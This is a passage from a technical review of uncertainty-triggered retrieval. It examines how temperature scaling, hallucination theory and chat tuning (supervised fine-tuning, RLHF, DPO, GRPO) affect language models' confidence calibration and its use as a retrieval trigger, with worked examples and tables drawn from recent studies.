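In five of the six cases, searching for the uncertain questions would have spoiled more answers than it fixed, although Wang and colleagues take these numbers as support for the assumption. With Llama, the score flagged most of the answers that retrieval could fix, as only 0.4% to 1.4% of questions were fixable but below the threshold. But it didn't separate them from the answers that retrieval would spoil. The numbers are rough evidence, however, because they don't match the paper's main results. At least 16% of the Natural Questions items must be above the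 threshold with Llama, while the main results give a trigger rate of 0.8% at supposedly the same threshold.

Recognizing uncertainty and estimating the value of a search are separate problems. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how post-training teaches models to search, makes this distinction and lists predicting the benefit of a search as an open problem. Measuring confidence again after the search may not solve it, because standard uncertainty scores may fail to rise when the retrieved evidence contradicts the answer (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026).

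### What rescaling can change

A correction that changes confidence scores but not their order, such as turning 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.95 into 0.30, doesn't change when the system retrieves once developers have retuned the threshold to match. It can still help developers who would otherwise have used a poor threshold.

This holds only if the correction applies to the final score that the trigger reads. Temperature scaling acts earlier, on the model's raw scores for every possible token, and can change which of two tokens looks less certain. Imagine one position where two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, and another where the top token has 0.55 and 1,000 rivals share the remaining 0.45 equally. At temperature 2, each probability becomes proportional to its square root. The two-way split stays at 0.5, while the token with 1,000 rivals falls to

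$$\frac{\sqrt{0.55}}{\sqrt{0.55}+1000\sqrt{0.00045}}\approx 0.03$$

Before temperature scaling, a threshold of 0.52 would have triggered a search at the two-way split but not at the other position. After scaling, a threshold of 0.4 does the opposite, and no threshold can restore the original choice. The new order may well be better in this example, because the other position has an entropy of about 5.5 bits, compared with 1 bit at the two-way split, and looks more like a name the model doesn't know. So temperature scaling might improve or worsen a trigger that uses single-token confidence, even if the threshold is retuned. It never changes the order if only two tokens are possible at each position.

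Averaging can cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues convert the gap between the two highest logits at each token into an uncertainty of $e^{-\text{gap}/3}$, then average over the draft. The conversion preserves the order of individual tokens, but it can change the order of drafts. For example, a two-token draft with gaps of 0 and 10 looks more certain than one with gaps of 4 and 4 by average gap (5 against 4), but less certain by average uncertainty (0.52 against 0.26).

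### Why the lowest token is a noisy signal

The formula uses the chance that an answer is right, while FLARE reacts to any low token probability, including one caused only by a choice of wording. In written-out reasoning, many uncertain tokens come from such choices. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that only a minority of tokens had high entropy, and that these were often connecting words such as "however", "thus" and "because". In *Where Reasoning Breaks* (2026), which used logic puzzles, connecting words made up 4.05% of all tokens from a Gemma model but were 5.77 times as common among the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy, or nearly a quarter of that group. For a Phi model, they were about twice as common there as elsewhere. Uncertainty at "however" may matter because the reasoning can branch there, but retrieving documents is unlikely to settle which branch to take. More generally,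 *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) points out that a single entropy value mixes uncertainty about the structure of the text with uncertainty about its content.

Longer sentences are more likely to trigger false alarms because of wording, so a search triggered by a longer sentence is less likely to concern a missing fact. The table assumes that each token independently has a 3% chance of falling below the threshold because of wording alone, so a 20-token sentence has a $1-0.97^{20}$, or 46%, chance of a false alarm. It also assumes that 20% of sentences contain a fact the model doesn't know, and that these sentences always trigger a search.

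| Tokens in sentence | Chance of a trigger from wording alone | Share of searches with a missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 64% |
| 20 | 46% | 35% |
| 40 | 70% | 26% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but a search triggered in a short sentence is more than twice as likely to be about a missing fact as one triggered in a long sentence. Changing the threshold would change all three rows but would not remove the effect of length.

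DRAGIN's filter for function words removes some of these false alarms. But Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *QuCo-RAG* where DRAGIN assigned high uncertainty to "II", which the model had copied from the question, and low uncertainty to "Mario Camerini", the wrong director. They chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. A false alarm at "II" triggers an unnecessary search, while failing to flag the director leaves a wrong name in the answer.

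### Scores stuck at 1

A ranking also fails when many answers have the same score. Zellinger and Thomson measured confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, as the highest probability among the answer options. GPT-4o mini had a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of the questions, GPT-4o on 22.7%, and Llama 3.1 405B on 0.1%. All three models were instruction-tuned, so chat tuning alone doesn't explain the ties. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save computation, may be one cause.

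A threshold must treat all the tied answers alike. With GPT-4o mini on MMLU, the trigger rate can be anything up to about 54%, and then it jumps to 100%. Suppose 80% of the tied answers are certain to be right and the other 20% have an even chance, so the group is 90% right overall. With the earlier values of $g$, $h$ and $c$, a search is worth 0.15 for each of the uncertain answers but −0.13 on average across the group. The system should therefore not search for any of the group, and it loses the useful searches because the tied scores don't distinguish the uncertain answers from the certain ones.

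Scores that are close to 1 but below it are less of a problem. Zellinger and Thomson spread them out by replacing $p$ with $\log(1/(1-p))$, which turns 0.98, 0.99 and 0.999 into 3.9, 4.6 and 6.9. This makes it easier to fit a calibration curve, but it doesn't change the order of the scores and can't separate scores of exactly 1.0.

### Predicting text and being right

Pre-training rewards a model for matching its training text, so a common error can get a high probability. If 90% of the sentences about some event repeat a myth, the best prediction gives the myth a probability of 0.9. Such a high score would not trigger retrieval. The model would be badly calibrated about what is true despite being well calibrated about what people write.

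Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that predicting text and telling the truth can conflict even if the training text contains no errors. One of their examples is a sentence about a named person who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Such sentences are common, so a good predictor must give them some probability, but one that the model makes up will almost certainly be false.

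Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. Some facts of this kind appear only once in the training data. By a standard statistical estimate due to Good and Turing, the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the probability that the next observation will be new. A model that matches the distribution of text must therefore give about that much probability to statements it has never seen. Far more of these are false than true, and the model has no way to tell which are which. With at least 99% probability over the training data,

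$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{Facts}|}{|\text{Possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by $n$, the number of training documents. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without the equal-frequency assumption, the bound becomes uninformative once the training data are large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. In simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once, which supports the basic relationship. Giving extra weight to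 about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate.

A trigger that relies on a model's confidence can work even if the model often produces false statements, as long as those statements have low probabilities. The theorem, which Min and colleagues cite as a fundamental reason to distrust such triggers, is about how often false statements occur and doesn't prevent them from having low probabilities. Suppose a calibrated model knows nothing about a person's birthday and treats all 365 dates as equally likely. Any date it gives will be wrong 99.7% of the time, but will have a probability of only 0.3%. Even the month alone would have a probability of about 8%, far below the thresholds FLARE used, so the system would search almost every time.

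Kalai and Vempala give an even clearer example. To show that their bound can't be much higher, they construct a nearly calibrated model that splits part of its probability equally among the facts it has seen and the rest equally among all other statements. With 1,000 known facts, a million unseen statements and 20% of the probability on the unseen ones, each known fact has a probability of 0.0008 and each unseen statement has one of 0.0000002. This model hallucinates about as often as the theorem requires, yet a single threshold between those two probabilities catches every hallucination. Kalai and Vempala say their result is consistent with evidence that models can recognize their own hallucinations.

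Their definition of calibration also differs from the one a trigger needs. It compares the probability that a model generates a piece of information with how often that information occurs in text, and it applies to facts rather than tokens. Old models that predicted each word from the previous two were naturally calibrated at the token level, although they mostly produced gibberish. Neither kind of calibration guarantees that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

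The birthday argument is weaker when there are few possible answers. A calibrated guess on a yes/no question has a probability of 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.4 that FLARE used on one dataset, so it would not trigger retrieval. The argument also fails if a model gives one invented date a probability of 0.9, although the theorem does not require a calibrated model to do this. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. This suggests that its probability was spread over several dates, which a trigger could have detected.

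## Are chat-tuned models worse calibrated than their base versions?

On multiple-choice questions, chat-tuned models are nearly always worse calibrated than the base models they came from, usually because they are overconfident. A new threshold can correct for overconfidence as long as the scores still rank right answers above wrong ones. Fewer experiments have tested this ranking. Most comparisons also use the probability of an option letter, which is quite different from the token probabilities that FLARE checks in running text.

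### Comparisons from 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. They also ran a quick test on models they had trained further with RLHF, and these looked very poorly calibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 for three different sets of questions removed most of the miscalibration.

Suppose a tuned model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. At a temperature of 2.5, the top option falls to

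$$\frac{0.97^{0.4}}{0.97^{0.4}+3\times 0.01^{0.4}}\approx 0.68$$

If the base model also gave this option 0.68, tuning has sharpened the probabilities without changing the model's knowledge. A trigger with a threshold of 0.8 would then start a search with the base model but not with the tuned one. A single temperature worked on all three sets, which suggests that tuning had sharpened the probabilities by a similar amount on each. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

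OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. GPT-4's ECE on part of MMLU rose from 0.007 to 0.074. Developers rarely publish such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama with Vicuna, a chat model built from it, and Llama 2 with Llama-2-Chat. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the seven tasks ranged from logic puzzles to judging film reviews. Averaged over the tasks, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. The accuracy gap between base and tuned models shrank or reversed as size increased, but the calibration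 gap remained.

The base models needed help with the format, however. Without worked examples they were underconfident, because they often didn't begin an answer with a letter. He and colleagues therefore split the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ into two factors, where $F$ is the format of the answer:

$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,F)\,p(F\mid x)$$

If a base model has a 40% chance of answering with a letter, and a 90% chance of choosing B when it does, B's probability is only 0.36. Worked examples that make the model almost certain to answer with a letter raise this to about 0.9, though the model is no more confident that B is correct. In the experiments, five examples made the base models well calibrated but improved the tuned models' calibration only a little.

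The researchers also tried the temperature of 2.5 on Llama-2-Chat 70B. It worked fairly well as a single setting for all tasks, but the best temperature varied widely by task. The sharpening was therefore less uniform than Kadavath and colleagues' three sets of questions suggested.

### Six recent pairs

The clearest current evidence comes from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). The paper tested six open base models and their chat-tuned versions on MMLU, using the probabilities of the option letters as confidence. Each tuned model answered the questions twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with its chat template, which marks the user's words and the assistant's. This separates the effect of the training from that of the chat format.

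| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
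| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1% | 71.8% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Chat tuning made all six models more accurate but less well calibrated. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points and ECE rose by 13.1 points, to about three times the base models' level. ECE rose by only 2 points for the larger Llama but by 32 points for the smaller Gemma.

With its template, the smaller Gemma was about as overconfident as a model can be. It answered 58.1% of the questions correctly. A model with that accuracy and 100% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 0.419. It would also score 0.419 on the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Gemma scored 0.421 and 0.416. (The paper describes scoring all four options for each question, but a Brier score this high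 is possible only if the chosen option alone counts.)

These results agree with *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), which also compares open models on MMLU before and after instruction tuning. The tuned models were visibly overconfident, even though their developers had used different training datasets.

### What the chat template adds

The chat template raised ECE for all six models, by 0.027 on average. That is about a sixth of the total increase, so most of the increase occurred without the chat format. Some of the 0.027 may also come from differences in the prompts' wording. The plain prompt introduced "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the chat prompt contained an instruction to answer the question.

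In a second test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of the word "true". Tuning again raised ECE for all six models, but adding the template raised it further for only three and lowered it for the other three.

The researchers attribute the template's harm to an "ownership bias". When they presented an answer as the tuned model's own, the model assigned "true" a probability that was on average 0.158 higher than when they presented the same answer as the user's. GPT-5.2 showed a smaller difference of 0.076. This bias could matter for systems that ask a model to check its own answer. But it can't directly explain the 0.027 increase in the first test, because the researchers measured the letter probabilities in that test before the model answered.

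He et al. found that tuned models were overconfident with and without conversation-style prompts. With those prompts, however, worked examples did improve their calibration, so the chat format may affect how well other remedies work.

### Exceptions to the pattern

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) extended the GPT-4 test to up to 20 models and four sets of questions, ranging from MMLU to graduate-level science. Instruction tuning worsened calibration in most model families. On nearly every question, many tuned models put almost all their probability on a single answer letter, which the researchers call polarization. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception.

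Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before choosing a letter, differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were polarized. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family and the reasoning version of Qwen3 still spread their probability over several letters and were calibrated about as well as base models or better. Further training doesn't always harm calibration. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain the split, but the developers have not published enough detail to check.

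The format problem that He and colleagues identified was severe here. With the chosen prompt, base models put an average of only 24% of their probability on the four answer letters, compared with 99% for instruction-tuned models. Müller and colleagues forced every model to produce a letter and rescaled the four probabilities to add up to one. This allows a fair comparison of how the models choose between answers, but FLARE uses raw probabilities, so it would treat a low probability caused by the answer format as a lack of knowledge.

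The choice of confidence score can also reverse the result. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared seven pairs of open models on five tasks. When confidence was scored on option letters, tuning worsened calibration for every pair on every task, as measured by static calibration error, which is similar to ECE but covers all the options instead of only the chosen one.

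Oh and Hwang then scored the full text of each option by its least likely token, much as FLARE scores a sentence. With this scoring, tuning improved calibration in four cases. For Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the error fell by 1% to 6% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, and PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. These improvements are small, but tuning had made the same models worse calibrated on the same tasks when they were scored by option letters.

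### Does the ranking get worse too?

Developers can't tell from a higher ECE whether a new threshold would fix the trigger. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no AUROC for the six recent pairs, so their results don't settle the question. The pairs' average Brier score rose from 0.153 to 0.217 with tuning, but the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and overconfidence alone can raise it.

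The best direct evidence comes from a single pair of older models. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The models answered each question twelve times in their own words, and the researchers used how much the answers varied in meaning as the uncertainty score. They call the result calibration, but they measured it with AUROC.

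| Questions and samples | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, twelve answers | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Six wordings, two answers each | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

With a single wording, the chat model's AUROC was 0.08 to 0.10 lower than the base model's. It was still well above 0.5, so the chat model's uncertainty remained useful for deciding when to search. Rephrasing the question closed about half the gap and hardly affected the base model. The chat model's answers depended more on wording. When Cox and colleagues used two wordings of each TriviaQA question, wording accounted for 38% of the variation in the chat model's answers and 34% in the base model's. The figure would be about 17% for a model unaffected by wording.

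Measuring confidence by repeated sampling may overstate how much AUROC a trigger that uses token probabilities would lose. If an answer has a probability of 0.99, all twelve samples will agree 89% of the time. If the probability is 0.999, they will agree 99% of the time. It is therefore hard to distinguish the two cases with twelve samples, but a probability threshold of 0.995 would separate them. A chat model with sharper probabilities could lose more AUROC when confidence is measured by sampling than when it is taken directly from the probabilities.

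Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, did use log probabilities, from Llama with 70 billion parameters. RLHF generally made both ECE and a second measure worse. That second measure, which they call AUC, is not AUROC. It comes from ordering the questions by confidence, letting the model answer only the most confident share, and plotting accuracy as that share grows. A better ranking raises the area under this curve, but so does getting more answers right overall. The drop in AUC is therefore weaker evidence of a worse ranking than a drop in AUROC would be. (The paper is better known for its finding that chat models can state their confidence in words more accurately than their probabilities suggest.)

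Müller and colleagues go further and argue that a polarized model has lost all discriminative signal and that no temperature can restore it, because once one letter is far ahead of the others, the remaining differences between scores are mostly noise. But they ran the letter test at only one temperature, so they didn't check whether a higher one would help. Unless the scores are exactly tied, small differences between scores close to 1 could still separate right answers from wrong ones.

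Kadavath and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, at least for their own models. After they raised the temperature, the calibration curves lay close to the diagonal, so options with higher probabilities were correct more often. The tuned models must therefore have kept much of the information about which options were right. The two accounts could both be true, since Kadavath and colleagues tested models from 2022 and Müller and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025. Researchers could find out by measuring AUROC on the letter probabilities before and after tuning and counting the scores that are exactly 1.

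### From option letters to sentences

The comparisons mostly agree on the direction of the change, but only some of them measure anything close to what a retrieval trigger uses.

| Comparison | What the model answers with | Confidence score | Measure | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Option letter | Letter probability | ECE | Worse for every model |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Option letter | Letter probability | ECE | Worse for all six pairs |
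| Müller and colleagues | Option letter | Rescaled letter probability | ECE and calibration plots | Worse in most families |
| Oh and Hwang | Text of an option | Least likely token | Static calibration error | Better in four cases |
| Tian and colleagues | Answer to a question | Log probability | ECE and AUC | Generally worse |
| Cox and colleagues | Short free answer | Variation among twelve answers | AUROC | Worse on both datasets |

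Chat tuning may make a model surer of both its phrasing and its facts. If it mainly makes the phrasing more predictable, FLARE will trigger fewer unnecessary retrievals and might work better than with the base model. If it also raises the probability of invented names and dates, FLARE will miss errors it should catch. Tests with option letters are evidence of the second effect, because they show tuned models becoming too sure of wrong answers, but they can't measure the first, because an option letter leaves the model no choice of wording.

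Oh and Hwang's least-likely-token score comes closest to FLARE's rule, and it gave the most mixed results. But it was computed on endings the models had not written, including wrong ones, while FLARE scores a draft the model has written. A model usually generates tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own mistakes may contain no token as improbable as those in a supplied wrong answer.

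Base and chat-tuned models are harder to compare on longer free answers because base models are poor at producing them. Müller and colleagues left base models out of their tests of long answers for this reason. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues included a version of MMLU without answer options, but they used it to study the ownership bias in tuned models, so it doesn't show how tuning changes confidence in free text. Worked examples can get a base model to write comparable answers, but He and colleagues found that they can also change its probabilities.

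Reasoning models add a further difficulty because Müller and colleagues measured the probability of the answer letter only after the model had finished its chain of thought. If the reasoning ends by naming option B, the letter B will have a probability close to 1, though the model may have been much less certain when it first settled on B. FLARE checks every sentence as the model writes it, so it could still catch that earlier uncertainty.

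## Which part of chat tuning changes the probabilities, and why?

Preference training and reinforcement learning push probabilities towards 0 and 1 because they reward a model for picking the better answer, but not for accurately estimating its chance of being right. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pre-training, so in theory it should distort the probabilities less. It does in some experiments, but in others it causes most of the distortion, probably because the model trains on a small, narrow dataset several times.

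### Why next-token training rewards honest probabilities

Pre-training penalizes a model least when its probabilities match the true frequencies. If a word comes next 70% of the time and the model gives it a probability of $q$, the average penalty is

$$-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is zero only at $q=0.7$. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.61 there, compared with 0.69 at $q=0.5$ and 0.93 at $q=0.95$. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true frequency.

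Now replace the penalty with a reward of 1 for a right answer. If answer A is right 70% of the time, answer B is right otherwise, and the model gives A with probability $q$, the average reward is

$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$$

This is a straight line that peaks at $q=1$, and it would still peak there if A were right only 51% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows more generally that, without constraints, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests that this change of objective partly explains why tuned models produce less varied text.

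### How far the reward moves the probabilities

Developers usually do hold the model back, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the starting model gives to answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ for the probability after training, and $r(y)$ for the reward. Training maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. To find the maximum, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

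$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\log\pi(y)$ gives $\log\pi_0(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. So the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the same result another way, by rewriting the objective as $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. That is largest when the two are equal, so there is only one optimum.

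If a model splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two answers and the reward is one point higher for the first, tuning with $\beta=0.5$ multiplies the odds of the first answer by $e^{1/0.5}\approx 7.39$. The odds rise from 1.5 to 11.1, a split of about 0.92 to 0.08.

The reward gap in that example is large. Suppose instead that the first answer is right for 60% of a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, the second is right for the other 40%, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The first answer's probability rises to 0.69 at $\beta=0.5$ and to 0.99 at $\beta=0.05$, although the calibrated probability is still 0.6.

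Human preferences produce the same effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that when there are two possible outcomes, this kind of training raises the population's preferences to the power $1/\beta$, often the 10th or even the 100th. If 60% of annotators prefer one of two equally likely wordings and $\beta=0.1$, the odds go from 1.5 to $1.5^{10}\approx 58$, and the model uses the preferred wording 98% of the time. The formula would sharpen a mild preference for one birthplace over another just as much.

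### When the result is only a lower temperature

Suppose the reward rises in step with the starting model's own log probability, so that $r(y)=a+k\log\pi_0(y)$ for some constants $a$ and $k$. Putting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{1+k/\beta}$$

Temperature raises probabilities to a power and renormalizes them, so the result is the starting model at temperature $\beta/(\beta+k)$. With $k=\beta$, the temperature is 0.5, and a 0.6/0.4 split becomes 0.69/0.31. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proves the equivalence in general. One reason to expect rewards of roughly this form is that annotators tend to prefer familiar text, to which a base model assigns high probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias.

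This would make calibration easier to restore, because a single number could then undo the change. But the temperature applies to whole answers, while temperature scaling usually acts on tokens. For example, suppose a model is equally likely to start an answer with "A" or "B". "A" has one possible ending and "B" has two equally likely ones, so the three complete answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A temperature of 0.5 on complete answers raises the first to 0.67, while the same temperature on each token leaves it at 0.5.

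Rewards also depend on things other than familiarity, such as whether the answer is true. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before tuning and only the second receives a reward of 1, tuning with $\beta=0.5$ changes the probabilities to 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. Adjusting the temperature can't produce this result because it never changes which answer is most probable.

Reward training can also improve a model's calibration. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward that measures how far the starting model's probability for each output falls below the true probability, which makes the true distribution the optimum. For example, if the starting model splits two outputs 0.6/0.4 and the true split is 0.8/0.2, a reward gap of 0.49 at $\beta=0.5$ moves the optimum to 0.8/0.2. Setting this reward requires knowing the true distribution, which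 a plain reward for being right doesn't contain.

### Why direct preference optimization has the same optimum

DPO has no reward model, but it starts from the formula above, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. Solved for the reward, the formula reads

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Preference models commonly assume that people choose $y_w$ over $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The term with $Z$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels, leaving the expression inside the DPO loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this expression to fit the model directly to the observed choices. If 60% of annotators prefer the first of two equally likely responses and $\beta=0.1$, the best fit again gives the first response 98%.

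The DPO loss is a log loss, and therefore a proper scoring rule, but it scores a forecast of which response an annotator will prefer. A model's forecasts of annotators' choices can be calibrated even when the probabilities it assigns to the responses are badly inflated.

Most pairs also have just one label. The observed preference is then 100%, and the loss keeps falling however far apart training pushes the two responses. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Alignment Paradox* that the gradient for such a pair never reaches zero. They then trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten epochs (passes through the data) and measured confidence by length-normalized sequence likelihood. Between the first epoch and the tenth, ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Out of 22,267 questions, the number answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 0.95 rose from 1,630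 to a peak of 2,409 in the eighth epoch. Ten epochs was meant as a stress test, and the effect varied by model. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the two highest logits showed no runaway growth.

### Supervised tuning or preference training?

According to the theory so far, rewards and preferences change the probabilities. Zhu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after tuning one base model, LLaMA-7B, in several ways. They used two instruction datasets, cut to the same size. Alpaca has 52,000 examples that a GPT model produced from 175 seed tasks, while volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant conversations. Some runs trained all the weights, and others used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. After each of three epochs, the researchers measured ECE on the next token of ordinary text, the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and the option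 letters in MMLU.

Training all the weights on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and training on OpenAssistant harmed it less. In nearly every run, calibration got worse with more epochs, though with LoRA the later epochs often added only about 0.001 to the ECE. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch, but then deteriorated quickly. The researchers followed the Alpaca run with three epochs of reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings, and saw no significant further harm to calibration.

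In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple offer a theory that favours supervised tuning. They sample 50 answers to a question, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from the largest group to the others would lower its average log loss on those questions by about 0.023. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

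Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pre-training makes all such easy improvements. To make this one, the model must adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, so it needs some internal estimate of which answer it will give. They therefore expect good calibration when the training uses a proper loss, the questions resemble the training data, and the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. Supervised fine-tuning uses a proper loss, but DPO and reinforcement learning don't.

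One test of which part of chat tuning changes the probabilities compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised tuning only, and one with supervised tuning followed by DPO. The base and supervised models were fairly well calibrated, and the DPO model was significantly worse. Across more than 650 evaluations of models from several developers, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many tuned ones were overconfident.

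### The same data under three kinds of training

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared the methods more directly. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same seven tasks for 1,600 steps each, using supervised tuning, DPO or GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at each question). For classification tasks, they used the probability of the chosen label as the confidence score. For open answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

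| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues state in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made the confidence scores less reliable, but the averages don't really support this. Both methods lowered ECE, GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged, and DPO's drop in AUROC comes almost entirely from GSM8K, a set of math problems, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The task closest to a retrieval trigger's is TriviaQA without documents, and there supervised tuning, GRPO and DPO all improved both measures. Supervised tuning still had a much lower ECE, at 0.050 compared with 0.191 for GRPO and 0.172 for DPO. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE of the reward-trained models to their higher accuracy, but accuracy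 hardly changed on TriviaQA.

The TriviaQA results illustrate the scoring-rule argument. The table shows five of ten equal groups of answers, sorted by confidence and starting with the least confident.

| Group | Supervised: confidence | Supervised: right | GRPO: confidence | GRPO: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 5% | 0.000 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.312 | 23% | 0.000 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.457 | 44% | 0.011 | 44% |
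| 6 | 0.644 | 64% | 0.959 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.938 | 98% | 1.000 | 96% |

GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. The best policy under that reward is to say "Yes" whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Consistent with this, the GRPO model's confidence jumped from almost 0 to almost 1 between the group that was right 44% of the time and the group that was right 67% of the time. The starting model made the same jump too early, between the groups that were right 24% and 34% of the time, so GRPO moved the jump to the right place without making it less steep. Training with log loss on the same verdicts produced graded scores.

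This is good evidence about the two objectives but weaker evidence about ordinary chat tuning. The supervised data included right and wrong answers, each labeled with the correct verdict, so the training directly adjusted the confidence score that the researchers later measured. Typical instruction data contain good responses and no verdicts on bad ones. The starting model had also already undergone reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows how to repair a tuned model but can't show what supervised tuning does to a base model.

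### Why the results conflict

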